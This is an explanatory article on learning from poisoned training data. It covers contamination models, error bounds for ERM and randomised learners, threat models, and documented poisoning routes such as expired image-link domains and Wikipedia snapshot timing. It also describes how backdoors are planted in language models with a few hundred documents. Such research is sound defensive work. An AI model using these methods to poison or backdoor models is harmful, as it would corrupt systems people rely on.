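# Robust learning from adversarially chosen and poisoned training samples

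## Learning when someone else picks the training samples

Robust learning is the study of machine learning from data that an adversary has partly or wholly chosen. Whoever supplies the training samples has some control over how the trained system behaves. For example, spammers can influence a spam filter trained on user reports by submitting reports of their own. Learning theorists, statisticians, security researchers and information theorists have studied how much damage such an adversary can do and how a learner can limit it. Their results often do not carry over from one version of the problem to another, because the versions differ in what the adversary can do.

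### A cut-off on a line

Suppose a food company wants to tell from one sensor reading whether a batch has spoiled. Readings run from 0 to 100, and a batch is spoiled exactly when its reading is 50 or more, though the company doesn't know this. The company has records of old batches that somebody opened and checked. Each record is a sample, made up of a reading x and a label y, which is 1 for spoiled and 0 for fine. From these samples, the company's software (the learner) has to produce a rule, also called a hypothesis, that labels any future reading. Here the learner considers only rules of the form "spoiled if the reading is at least t", so choosing a rule means choosing the cut-off t.

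A rule's training error is the share of the training samples that it mislabels. But the company cares about the error on the clean distribution, which is the chance that the rule mislabels a new, genuine batch. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) writes this as error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where h is the learner's rule, f is the true rule and x is a random reading from the distribution D of real batches. If real readings are spread evenly over the scale, a cut-off at 53 has an error of 3 percent, because it mislabels only the readings between 50 and 53.

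The obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training set. Often many rules tie. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) illustrates this with these cut-off rules, which it calls threshold functions. Any t between the highest reading marked fine and the lowest reading marked spoiled has zero training error. With 1,000 honest samples the tie is harmless, because the gap around 50 is about 0.2 wide on average and a cut-off anywhere inside it almost always has an error below half a percent.

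The standard way to work out how many honest samples are enough uses the model in Servedio's title, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this model, a learner succeeds if, whatever the distribution D, its rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for unlucky samples, which can occur even when sampling is honest. For a finite list of N candidate rules that includes the true one, any rule on the list that makes no training errors meets this standard once the learner has (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) samples. If the company allows only the 101 whole-number cut-offs from 0 to 100, and wants an error of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, about 760 records are enough.

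Without the restriction to whole numbers there are infinitely many cut-offs and the formula breaks down. What replaces ln N, roughly speaking, is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can label one point either way, by putting t above it or below it. They can't do this with two points, since no cut-off marks the lower reading spoiled and the higher one fine. So their VC dimension is 1. Linear rules on n numerical inputs have VC dimension n + 1, and the number of honest samples that a learner needs grows in proportion to the dimension. Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, states the theorem at the bottom of all this: a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and ERM then does the job. (The same note constructs exceptions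 with dimension 1 where ERM fails badly, but they turn on fine points of measure theory.)

### Three assumptions about where samples come from

So far, we have assumed that each sample is drawn independently from D and carries its true label. Most learning theory starts from these assumptions.

A weaker assumption is that the set is mostly clean. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) define this as bounded contamination in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. An adversary looks at all n honest samples and replaces at most ηn of them with anything it chooses, where η is the corruption rate. The learner receives the resulting set without being told which samples are poisoned. Success still means low error on the clean distribution, since the company wants to be right about real batches.

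A few forgeries can add a lot of error to the rule ERM chooses. Suppose the company has 1,000 clean records, spaced evenly with ten to each unit of the scale. A supplier who wants spoiled batches to pass gets into the file and can replace 50 records, so η is 0.05. The supplier deletes the 50 records with readings between 50 and 55, all correctly marked spoiled, and adds 50 forgeries, each with a reading of 59.8 and the label "fine". The true cut-off of 50 now disagrees with all 50 forgeries. A cut-off just above 59.8 agrees with all of them and is wrong only on the 48 genuine spoiled batches still on file between 55 and 59.8. ERM therefore moves the cut-off up to 59.8. The resulting rule is wrong on 9.8 percent of real batches, nearly twice the corruption rate.

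The company can't detect this from its own figures. The training error is 4.8 percent, slightly lower than the true rule's 5 percent. Holding back a random part of the file as a test set doesn't help, because that part contains forgeries at the same rate. A file a thousand times larger doesn't help either if η stays the same.

About half of the damage comes from the deletions. If the supplier had instead deleted 50 records from the bottom of the scale, the most damaging place for the forgeries would have been 54.8, and the error would have been 4.8 percent. Malicious noise is an older assumption in which chance decides which samples the adversary can replace. Under that assumption, the same trick moves the cut-off by a little over 5 points.

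Deletions can do harm without any false labels. If the supplier replaces the records between 50 and 55 with copies of honest records from elsewhere in the file, every cut-off from 50 to 55 has zero training error, and the learner cannot tell which one is right. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) proves that when the adversary must label truthfully and chance picks the samples it may replace, learning remains possible at any constant rate below 1, provided that some rule in the class fits all the honest data. If the adversary instead picks the samples after seeing them, learning can become impossible. False labels do more harm. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li) explains that even malicious noise makes learning impossible at a rate of one half, because the labels may then be equivalent to flips of a fair coin.

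No learner could meet the standard of low error on the clean distribution under the last of the three assumptions, where the adversary influences every sample. The supplier now writes the whole file, or at least influences each line, and may report a reading of 40 as spoiled on Monday and fine on Tuesday. There may be no clean distribution behind the records, and if there is one, the records need not reveal anything about it.

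The usual solution is to judge the learner on the sequence itself. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, and its total mistakes are then compared with those of the best single cut-off, chosen in hindsight. If the best cut-off gets 200 labels wrong out of 1,000 and the learner gets 230 wrong, the difference of 30 is the learner's regret. A learner may be able to achieve small regret even when it makes many mistakes. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) surveys prediction in both a probabilistic setting and a deterministic one, where no distribution generates the sequence. Information theorists also study a milder adversary who picks a distribution from a known list at each step, from which the sample is drawn at random. They call this an arbitrarily varying source and look for a scheme that works for every sequence of picks.

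### Guarantees and defences

A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds for every move the adversary may make. For the mostly clean set, this means that for every true rule in the class, every distribution D and every way of replacing up to ηn samples, the learner's error stays below a stated number with probability at least 1 − δ. The theory assumes a powerful adversary. In Kearns and Li, the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state.

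Such a bound has to come from an argument about the learner rather than from checking attacks one by one. For ERM on the company's file the argument is short (Klivans and colleagues give it in general form). The true rule makes at most 50 mistakes on the file, all on forgeries, so the rule ERM chooses also makes at most 50. At worst, all of those fall on genuine records, and the chosen rule is also wrong about all 50 records that the supplier deleted. That makes 100 mistakes on the original 1,000 records, or 10 percent, plus a small allowance for chance in the sampling. The argument holds whatever the forgeries look like. The supplier's attack reaches 9.8 percent, so the bound could hardly be lower.

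An empirical defence is a method that has worked against the attacks people have tried on it. Suppose the company adds a filter that deletes any record whose label disagrees with most of its ten nearest neighbours. The filter works well against a vandal who flips 50 labels at random places, because most flipped records sit among genuine ones and stand out. It fails against the supplier because the 50 forgeries at 59.8 are one another's nearest neighbours. All of them pass, and the filter deletes a handful of genuine records beside the cluster. A test against vandals alone would have given the filter a good score without revealing this weakness.

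Still, a guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the adversary and the data are true. The 10 percent figure no longer applies if the supplier replaced 80 records rather than the assumed 50, or if spoilage doesn't follow a cut-off. ERM can also be hard to compute. It is trivial for cut-offs on a line, but for linear rules on many inputs it is NP-hard in the worst case, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

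The supplier's attack also relied on knowing exactly how the learner would respond. A deterministic learner always turns the same samples into the same rule, which always gives the same answer to the same reading. A randomised learner tosses coins during training or at each prediction, so its error is a probability over the tosses as well as the readings. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) starts from an argument in which poisoned samples make two rules look equally good. Where the rules disagree, a learner that commits to one answer is wrong every time if the other rule is the true one. A learner that answers with a coin toss the adversary can't foresee is wrong there only half the time, whichever rule is true.

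Poisoning differs from test-time attacks, which change the inputs and leave the training data alone. A supplier who can't touch the file might tamper with the sensor on delivery day, so that a batch with a true reading of 51 shows 49. The cut-off is then correct, but the input is false. In a test-time attack, the rule is already fixed and the adversary works on one input at a time. A learner can be safe against either attack and still be vulnerable to the other. Backdoors need both, since the adversary poisons the training set so that the model later misbehaves on inputs that contain a chosen trigger.

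### Where the subject comes from

A year after publishing his learning model, Valiant extended it to handle errors. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) gave learning algorithms for certain logical formulas that provably tolerate a low but measurable rate of bad samples. Valiant suspected that learning might only be feasible when errors are very rare. Kearns and Li largely confirmed this in 1993 by showing that the rate of malicious errors a learner can tolerate is of the same order as the error it is aiming for, regardless of how many samples or how much computation it uses. They used an adversary so that they could assume nothing about how errors arise, and their examples of bad data came from a faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment, not an actual enemy. In 2002 Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz let the adversary see the whole clean sample before choosing what to corrupt,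 and called this nasty noise. It is the same as bounded contamination except that the number of replaced samples is random.

Information theorists studied adversarial data earlier, through compression. In Toby Berger's "source coding game" of 1971, an adversary called the switcher chooses which of several known sources supplies each symbol, and the problem is to compress the output as far as possible without distorting it too much. Berger's switcher cannot see in advance what the sources will produce. *The source coding game with a cheating switcher* (Palaiyanur, 2007) determines how far the output can be compressed when the switcher can see this. Rudolf Ahlswede studied communication channels that an adversary varies in the same way, and two techniques from his 1978 and 1986 papers also matter for learning. The first uses a secret random shuffle to turn a scheme that works against random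 conditions into one that works against every sequence of conditions. The second reduces the amount of secret randomness such a scheme needs.

Computer security researchers, who deal with real attackers, were writing about attacks through training data by 2006. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues published poisoning attacks on support vector machines, then a standard kind of classifier. Much of this work concerns targeted poisoning, where the adversary only wants an error on one particular input. The adversary in security work is usually weaker than the one in the theorems. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that malicious noise lets the adversary see the learner's full state, including its coin tosses, which a poisoner normally can't see. The two lines of work have since come closer together, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes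 the study of malicious and nasty noise as closely related to data poisoning. Some of the oldest theoretical questions were answered only very recently. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a randomised learner could reach the lowest conceivable error under malicious noise from a reasonable number of samples, and thought the question hard. Blanc showed in April 2026 that it can.

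## Writing down what the adversary can do

The food company's 10 percent bound depended on an assumption about how many records the supplier could replace. Anyone who wants such a bound for a real training set has to write down similar assumptions before choosing a method. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. It lists what the adversary can change, what they know and what they want, and whom the developer trusts.

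Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give a good short description of an adversary in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied image collections that researchers share as lists of web links, each with a caption. Their adversary has little skill or money. It can change what some of the links lead to, but it can't edit captions or add links. It has read the public list and has no inside information. Everyone who compiles or downloads the collection is honest. They also say that the attack depends on downloaders not checking whether an image has changed since the list came out. A developer can compare each of these statements with how they collect data.

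### What the description has to settle

Whether collecting more data helps depends on whether the adversary controls a fixed number of samples or a fixed fraction. If the supplier can forge only 50 records, growing the file from 1,000 records to 100,000 lowers η from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, and the bound on ERM's error falls with it. If the supplier forges one record in twenty, η stays at 5 percent however many records are collected. An outsider who puts pages on the web is usually closer to the fixed number, and a dishonest share of the annotators is closer to the fixed fraction. A tiny fraction isn't necessarily safe, though. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that for large models the absolute number of poisoned samples matters more than the percentage.

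The description also has to list what the adversary can do to a sample. In the company's file, adding forgeries and deleting true records each did about half of the damage. Relabelling is as bad as full replacement, because each false label removes a true record and adds a false one. If the supplier marks the 50 spoiled batches with readings from 54.9 to 59.8 as fine, a cut-off just above 59.8 makes 49 mistakes and the true cut-off makes 50, so ERM is again off by 9.8 points.

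If the adversary can only add samples, a perfect filter would recover the company's honest file. But no filter can recover a record that the supplier deleted or overwrote, so a developer who fears that needs an untouched copy. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, in which the list's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each image and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. An adversary who controls a link can then delete the image but not replace it. The check also discards images that were changed for honest reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched.

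Adversaries also differ in when they act. An oblivious adversary acts before anyone draws the honest samples, and an adaptive one reads them first. Someone who poisons web pages is usually oblivious, because they have to publish before the crawl, whereas an employee who can edit the finished file is adaptive. This difference determines which theorems apply and how much data to collect, since a learner can provably offset much of the adaptive adversary's advantage by drawing a larger sample and training on a random part of it. To tell which kind of adversary they face, the developer can ask when the last outsider lost the ability to change the data and what that person could have read by then.

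It is nearly always wise to assume that the adversary knows the training method. The company's nearest-neighbour filter failed against a supplier who knew how it worked. Under this assumption, a tester has to design an attack against the particular filter in use. Standard attacks are enough only if the adversary is assumed not to know the method, and results from such a test no longer apply once someone publishes the code.

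Knowing the method is different from knowing the coin tosses. A developer can publish every line of code and still draw the random seed after the data has closed. In that case the lower error that Blanc proved for randomised learners is available. If the seed sits in a public settings file, the adversary can predict everything and the learner might as well be deterministic. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar use of randomness for Wikipedia, whose official copies go through the articles in a predictable order. They estimate that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of articles, given that moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. (This assumes that the vandal doesn't come back under new account names.)

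The adversary's goal determines what to measure. If the goal is general damage, the error on clean data rises, and a bound on average error limits the harm. Such a bound is little help against targeted poisoning, because a rule that is wrong on one input in ten thousand may be wrong on exactly the input the adversary cares about. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a collection of 400 million, or 0.00025 percent, and left the captions unchanged. The attack changed the model's answer on the chosen image 60 percent of the time. A developer worried about targeted attacks needs a certificate for individual predictions. A bound on average error is even less help against backdoors, because the trigger may never occur in genuine data. A model can have no error on the clean distribution and still misbehave every time the trigger appears. According to Hershkovitz, effective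 attacks keep accuracy on ordinary inputs within about 1 percent of its level before the attack. Testing reveals the problem only on inputs that contain the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

### When each sample comes with its supplier's name

The descriptions so far treat the training set as a single pool, but the developer often knows which source supplied each sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows that this knowledge can make learning possible when it otherwise would not be.

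Suppose the company's 1,000 records came from twenty plants, 50 from each, and one plant is hostile. If the company pools the records, 50 forgeries can move the cut-off by about 5 points, and longer files from every plant don't help. If it keeps the plants' names, it can compare their files. For two files A and B, the company computes each cut-off's share of mistakes on A and on B, and takes the largest difference over all cut-offs as the distance between the files:

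d(A, B) = max over h of |error on A of h − error on B of h|

The company trusts a plant if its file is within a set distance of at least half of the others, then runs ERM on the trusted files combined. A file made up entirely of spoiled readings marked "fine" fails this test. The true cut-off misclassifies every reading in that file and none in the honest files, so its distance from them is 1, the maximum.

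A cleverer plant would forge less, but hostile plants are in the minority, so a file that is close to half of the others must be close to at least one honest file. Every cut-off then has nearly the same error on it as on honest data, and including it can't change ERM's result much. How much a hostile plant can still forge depends on the length of the files. With 50 records each, two honest files differ by roughly 10 percentage points through chance alone, and a hostile plant can forge within that margin. With 5,000, the margin is about 1 point. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the learner's excess error goes to zero as the files grow, for any fraction of hostile suppliers below one half. The result holds for every class of rules whose training errors converge to their true errors, including every class of finite VC dimension. It also holds, with a slightly weaker bound, if the adversary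 reads all the files before choosing which suppliers to corrupt.

A second theorem shows that confining the adversary to certain suppliers' files is not enough for the learner to succeed. The learner also needs to know which supplier each example came from. If α is the hostile fraction and the learner merges the files, there are cases where hostile suppliers force an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however long the files are. For one hostile plant in twenty, this is about 0.7 percent. A company that drops the column of plant names when it merges its spreadsheets therefore loses the guarantee.

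Adding suppliers does not make up for having few samples from each one. If each supplier provides m samples and a fixed fraction α of suppliers is hostile, the adversary can force an error above α/(8m) with a probability that does not depend on the number of suppliers. Sharing data still helps honest suppliers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error with k honest suppliers is at most 1/√(km) + α/√m. When 19 of 20 suppliers are honest, this bound is about 0.28/√m, compared with 1/√m for an honest supplier that trains alone.

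The theorem requires the honest suppliers to draw from the same distribution, so an honest plant in a hotter country might be mistaken for an adversary because its data differ. Computing the distance means searching over every rule in the class, which is easy for cut-offs but may be infeasible for larger classes (the theorem doesn't account for computing time). Suppliers' names also have to be hard to fake, because one firm that registers under enough of them becomes a majority.

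### What is known about real access

Most research on poisoning assumes that the adversary can alter the training set. Carlini and colleagues examined whether an adversary could do this in practice. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, a new owner can decide what its old links deliver. For each of ten image collections, they found that lapsed domains costing less than $60 a year carried at least 0.01 percent of the images. They then bought some of these domains, served no images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two collections for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

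Their figure for Wikipedia is less certain. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a bad edit made shortly before a copy stays in it even if moderators revert the edit within the hour. From eighteen months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker below that. Hershkovitz wrongly cites this estimate of what an attacker could have done as evidence of "measurable contamination of major training corpora".

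Six of the collections have since added fingerprints, and Carlini and colleagues wrote an option to check fingerprints in the most popular download tool. But three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper came without fingerprints.

Hershkovitz lists other routes of attack, including annotators, insiders, data brokers and shared pre-trained models. These need different threat descriptions because an annotator can usually relabel samples but not add any, while a broker may control a whole file. The evidence for these routes is weaker. In the memorandum, Hershkovitz cites a finding that 25 to 35 percent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, look suspicious or unreliable, and infers that 3 to 5 percent of annotators acting together could change a model. But careless workers don't coordinate, and nobody had observed such an attack.

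In 2026 people began publicly recruiting others to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a campaign that asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers a stream of faulty computer code. Its organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. It is unknown how many sites joined or whether any of the code got past the companies' filters. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that developers clean their data heavily, but that systems in hospitals or banks may be more exposed because they learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

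One such group got a visible result. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community of 46,000 followers and an AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely reported Donald Trump's death from rabies. This probably wasn't training-data poisoning. The false story gave 7 June as the date of death, and the summary repeated the story within weeks. DuckDuckGo runs on models from outside companies, as Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* explains, so the posts would have had to pass through another firm's training and release in that time. It is much more likely that the search feature fetched the posts and the model summarised them. That is also the much likelier explanation for a case Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, in which a writer invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his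 own website and leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Chatbots also cite websites of the pro-Russian Pravda network, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, but a citation doesn't show that the model learned anything from the site in training.

Harm to a deployed model through its training data is therefore documented much less often than access to that data. Hershkovitz presents four cases as prominent and real-world. One is the work of Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned nothing outside their own machines, and another is a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The Pravda case shows that slanted text was supplied, but not whether it affected training. That leaves Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users changed by talking to it.

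### Two descriptions filled in

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 10 million scraped pages and believes that an outsider can place 300 of them. The developer later fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set. This set has 2,000 samples, 100 from each of twenty contributors, one of whom is hostile.

| | Scraped pages | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
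| Size | 300 pages, a fixed number (η = 0.003%) | One contributor in twenty, 100 samples (η = 5%) |
| Operations | Adds pages, can't touch anyone else's | Writes all 100 of its own samples, can't touch anyone else's |
| Timing | Publishes before the crawl | Submits before the set closes, may have seen other samples |
| Training method | Assume known | Assume known |
| Random choices | Unknown if the developer draws the seed after the crawl | Unknown if the developer draws the seed after the set closes |
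| Likely aim | A backdoor or one wrong answer | Any of the three |

For the scraped pages, general damage is a minor concern. Since the outsider only adds pages, ERM could make at most 300 more mistakes on the other 9,999,700 than the best rule does. A language model isn't an exact ERM learner, so this is a guide to scale, not a guarantee. The developer should focus on backdoors and write the budget down as 300 pages rather than 0.003 percent. If the next crawl brings in 100 million pages, η drops to 0.0003 percent, but the 300 pages are still there, and researchers have planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes with only 250 documents. The figure of 300 is itself the weakest entry. If the outsider can really place 3,000 pages, every conclusion drawn from the smaller number can no longer be relied on.

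By the same argument, the hostile contributor could do general damage through the fine-tuning set, causing up to 100 extra mistakes on the 1,900 honest samples, or 5.3 percent. But here the developer knows who supplied each file and can compare them. If the task were as simple as the cut-off, honest files of 100 samples would differ by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a contributor who poisoned seven of their 100 samples would probably go unnoticed. Those seven are 0.35 percent of the 2,000 samples, too few to change the average error much. They might still be enough for a backdoor, which the theorem on named suppliers doesn't address because it covers only average error. A certificate for this set would have to allow for all 100 of the contributor's samples changing at once, because they come from one person.

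## Finding the lowest reachable error and what it costs to compute

A developer who has settled on a corruption rate η can check whether the error they want is possible before choosing a method, by looking for two rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose two rules in the class disagree on a share 2η of genuine inputs. Whichever rule is true, the adversary can use its full budget of η to relabel half of the records on which they disagree, so that the learner receives the same kind of data in both cases. Every answer the learner gives on those inputs is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 2η, so one of them is at least η.

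More data or computation can't lower this limit. If suppliers can forge 5 percent of the company's records, the company can't guarantee an error of 3 percent without reducing the share they can forge. How close a learner's error can get to η depends on whether the learner can use randomness and on what information it has about genuine inputs. Getting close can take an enormous amount of computation.

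### From 10 percent to 5

ERM comes within a factor of two of this floor. The argument behind the company's 10 percent bound works for any class of rules. The rule ERM chooses makes at most ηn mistakes on the genuine records still in the file and at most ηn on those the adversary removed. Its error is therefore at most 2η plus a sampling error ε, which can be made arbitrarily small with more data. Achieving a given ε takes at most on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension.

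Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, showed that no deterministic learner can guarantee a lower error. Suppose the company's sensor tends to stick, so that one batch in ten reads exactly 52 and no other batch reads between 50 and 53. Cut-offs at 50 and 53 then give different labels only at 52. Of 1,000 records, 100 have this reading, and the supplier changes the label on 50 of them. Half of the records at 52 are now labelled "spoiled" and half "fine", whichever cut-off is true. A deterministic learner must choose one label for 52, and if that label is wrong, it misclassifies 10 percent of batches. A learner that tosses a fair coin at 52 is wrong on 5 percent in either case.

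The argument depends on the sensor sticking, which makes one reading common. If no single reading were common, the learner could toss a coin once for each reading during training and keep the results, giving it a deterministic rule with nearly the same error as the randomised one. Blanc proves that common inputs are the only obstacle to this conversion, and remarks that in practice a developer could memorise the labels of such inputs.

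For a general class of rules, the learner has to hedge without knowing which records are forgeries. Blanc's solution treats every rule c in the class as possibly true and sets a condition on the learner's randomised rule h. Averaged over its coin tosses, the number of mistakes h makes on the records c fits must be at most half the number of records c misfits. In the file from the sticking sensor, each cut-off fits 50 of the records at 52 and misfits the other 50. So h may average at most 25 mistakes on each half, and it can meet both limits only by tossing a fair coin for the records at 52. Blanc proves that some h always meets the condition for every c at once.

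The true rule disagrees with at most ηn records, so h makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the genuine records still in the file. Even if h is wrong about all ηn deleted records, it makes at most 3ηn/2 mistakes in total. When η is 5 percent, the bound on the error falls from 10 percent to 7.5 percent.

If the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, 3η/2 is also the limit. Suppose the company sorts batches by product code instead of sensor reading. There are 1,000 codes, and any combination of labels is possible. Code A makes up about 5 percent of genuine batches and code B another 5 percent, while the other 998 codes have about 0.09 percent each. The supplier deletes nearly all of the B records, keeps just enough to make B look like one of the 998, and gives those the wrong label. It fills the gap with falsely labelled A records, so that the labels on A are evenly split. The learner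 can toss a coin on A, which costs 2.5 percent. It also gets B wrong, which costs 5 percent, because nothing in the file tells B apart from the other 998 codes and tossing coins on all of them would cost far more. The total is 7.5 percent. (The exact limit is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, so it matters for rich classes like this one and doesn't rule out a lower error for cut-offs on a line.)

Now suppose the company knows how common each code really is. It can see that B should make up 5 percent of the file but hardly appears, so it tosses a coin on B as well and brings the total error down to 5 percent. Blanc proves that for every class of finite VC dimension d, a learner that knows the distribution of genuine inputs can reach η + ε with on the order of d/ε² labelled samples. It can learn enough about the distribution from a clean sample of unlabelled inputs. If the adversary can only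 change labels, a randomised learner reaches η with no outside information, because it can see from the file how common each input is.

A developer can also use these results to work out the corruption rate each learner tolerates for a given target error. With a target of 3 percent and a large sample, ERM tolerates a corruption rate of 1.5 percent, the randomised learner 2 percent, and the learner that knows the genuine inputs 3 percent.

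Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose which records to delete, so the remaining genuine records are a fair sample. Mistakes then count only against these (1 − η)n records, and the extra η for deletions disappears. ERM's error is at most η/(1 − η), and the randomised learner's is at most half of that. At a noise rate of 5 percent, these limits are 5.3 and 2.6 percent, and each is optimal for its kind of learner. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues had proved the limit for randomised learners in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), but they could approach it only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a reasonable sample, they reached 6/7 of ERM's error, or 4.5 percent, using a method that nobody knows how to run efficiently.

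A randomised learner with these guarantees doesn't return a rule from the class. Blanc's builds a weighted collection of rules and predicts by a majority vote of seven drawn from it, except 3 times in 19, when it uses a single rule. The company would therefore have no single cut-off for an inspector to check. It could not avoid this by choosing at random among ordinary cut-offs, since Blanc proves that such mixtures can't match the optimal errors even for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. The developer also has to choose the learner to suit the threat, because no single learner is optimal against both malicious noise and label changes, whereas ERM was optimal against both among deterministic learners.

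### When the adversary wants one particular error

Targeted poisoning can force a higher error, because the adversary can use the whole budget on the samples that matter for one input. Suppose ten product codes each make up 1 percent of batches and η is 1 percent. An adversary who wants general damage can delete all the records of one code. If the learner then guesses on that code, it is wrong on 0.5 percent of batches. An adversary who knows which code comes next can delete that code's records instead. The learner then has to guess on all ten codes, which together make up 10 percent of batches, so its error is 5 percent.

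In 2022, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that when some rule in the class fits all genuine data (the realisable case), the best possible error is of order dη, where d is the class's VC dimension and η is the corruption rate. A deterministic learner achieves this, and randomisation can improve it by at most a constant factor. Linear rules on 1,000 inputs have a VC dimension of 1,001, so at a corruption rate of one in a thousand, dη already exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

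If no rule in the class fits the genuine data perfectly (the agnostic case), deterministic learners can fail completely. Suppose the only two rules are "always spoiled" and "always fine", and each genuine batch has an even chance of being spoiled. Even with clean data, no learner can be right more than half the time, and following the majority of 10,000 records does as well as any other method. But in 99.7 percent of samples, the number of spoiled records is within 150 of 5,000. An adversary who knows the next batch's label and can change 150 records, or 1.5 percent, can nearly always make the majority disagree with that label, which raises the error from 50 percent to almost 100 percent. The attack gets easier with a larger sample, because the share of records the adversary has to change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

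Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any deterministic learner, there is a case in which the adversary can force an error at least twice that of the best rule. If the best rule in that case is wrong nearly half the time, the adversary can force an error near 1.

A randomised learner can respond more gradually. Suppose its probability of answering "spoiled" rises linearly from 0, when a third of the records are spoiled, to 1, when two thirds are. Changing 1.5 percent of the records now moves this probability by only 4.5 percentage points, so the error on the even-chance batches is 54.5 percent instead of nearly 100. On clean data, however, this learner does about 4 points worse than one that follows the majority if 58 percent of batches are really spoiled. A gentler slope weakens the attack but increases the error on clean data, and the best compromise leaves an excess error proportional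 to √η.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extend this to every class of finite VC dimension. They prove that the best possible excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best rule in the class, is

Θ̃(min{√(dη), 1}),

where Θ̃ means that the upper and lower limits match up to constants and logarithms. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises. It needs at least 1/η samples, but collecting more won't get below the limit. For every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

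They also find that the learner's coin tosses need not be secret. Suppose the learner in the example draws one random number before training, uses it to set a threshold between one third and two thirds, and answers "spoiled" if the share of spoiled records is above that threshold. An adversary who sees the threshold can switch the answer only if the genuine share is within 1.5 points of it, and the chance of that is about 9 percent. The error rises to 54.5 percent, the same as before. A leaked seed therefore doesn't always make a randomised learner as weak as a deterministic one. But the learner must draw the seed after the distribution is fixed, or the adversary could pick a distribution whose share of spoiled records is right at the threshold.

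### Computing a rule with error η

Proving that a good rule exists doesn't provide a way to find it. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999), the conference version of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz's paper, said that its general algorithm might not be efficient. More recent work measures computation by the number of calls to an ERM oracle, a subroutine assumed to return the rule with the fewest mistakes on any set of labelled samples.

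By this measure, the learner with error 3η/2 is efficient. In each round, one ERM call finds the rule c whose condition h violates most, and the learner adds c to its collection. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε rounds. The constants in Blanc's proof give roughly 640/ε calls, or 64,000 at ε = 0.01. The original method for reaching η searched through all mixtures of majority votes, which nobody knew how to do efficiently, even with an ERM oracle. Klivans and colleagues solved this problem in September 2026.

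Their method starts from an idea of Blanc's, which is to estimate how much tampering each candidate rule would imply. Suppose c were the true rule. How many records must the adversary have changed to produce this file? Labels that disagree with c are one sign of tampering. A group of inputs that is more common in the file than among genuine inputs is another. The corruption certificate combines the two signs. For a candidate c and a group of inputs F, it is

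η(c, F) = Pr[c(x) ≠ y or x is in F, for records in the file] − Pr[x is in F, for genuine inputs].

If c were true and nobody had touched the file, no label would disagree with c and F would be about as common in the file as among genuine inputs, so the certificate would be close to zero. Each record the adversary replaces can raise it by at most 1/n. So if the certificate is 5 percent, the adversary must have changed about 5 percent of the file or more. In the example with product codes, let F be every code except B. These codes make up 99.9 percent of the file but only 95 percent of genuine batches. Even without labels, this difference shows that the adversary changed about 4.9 percent of the file or more.

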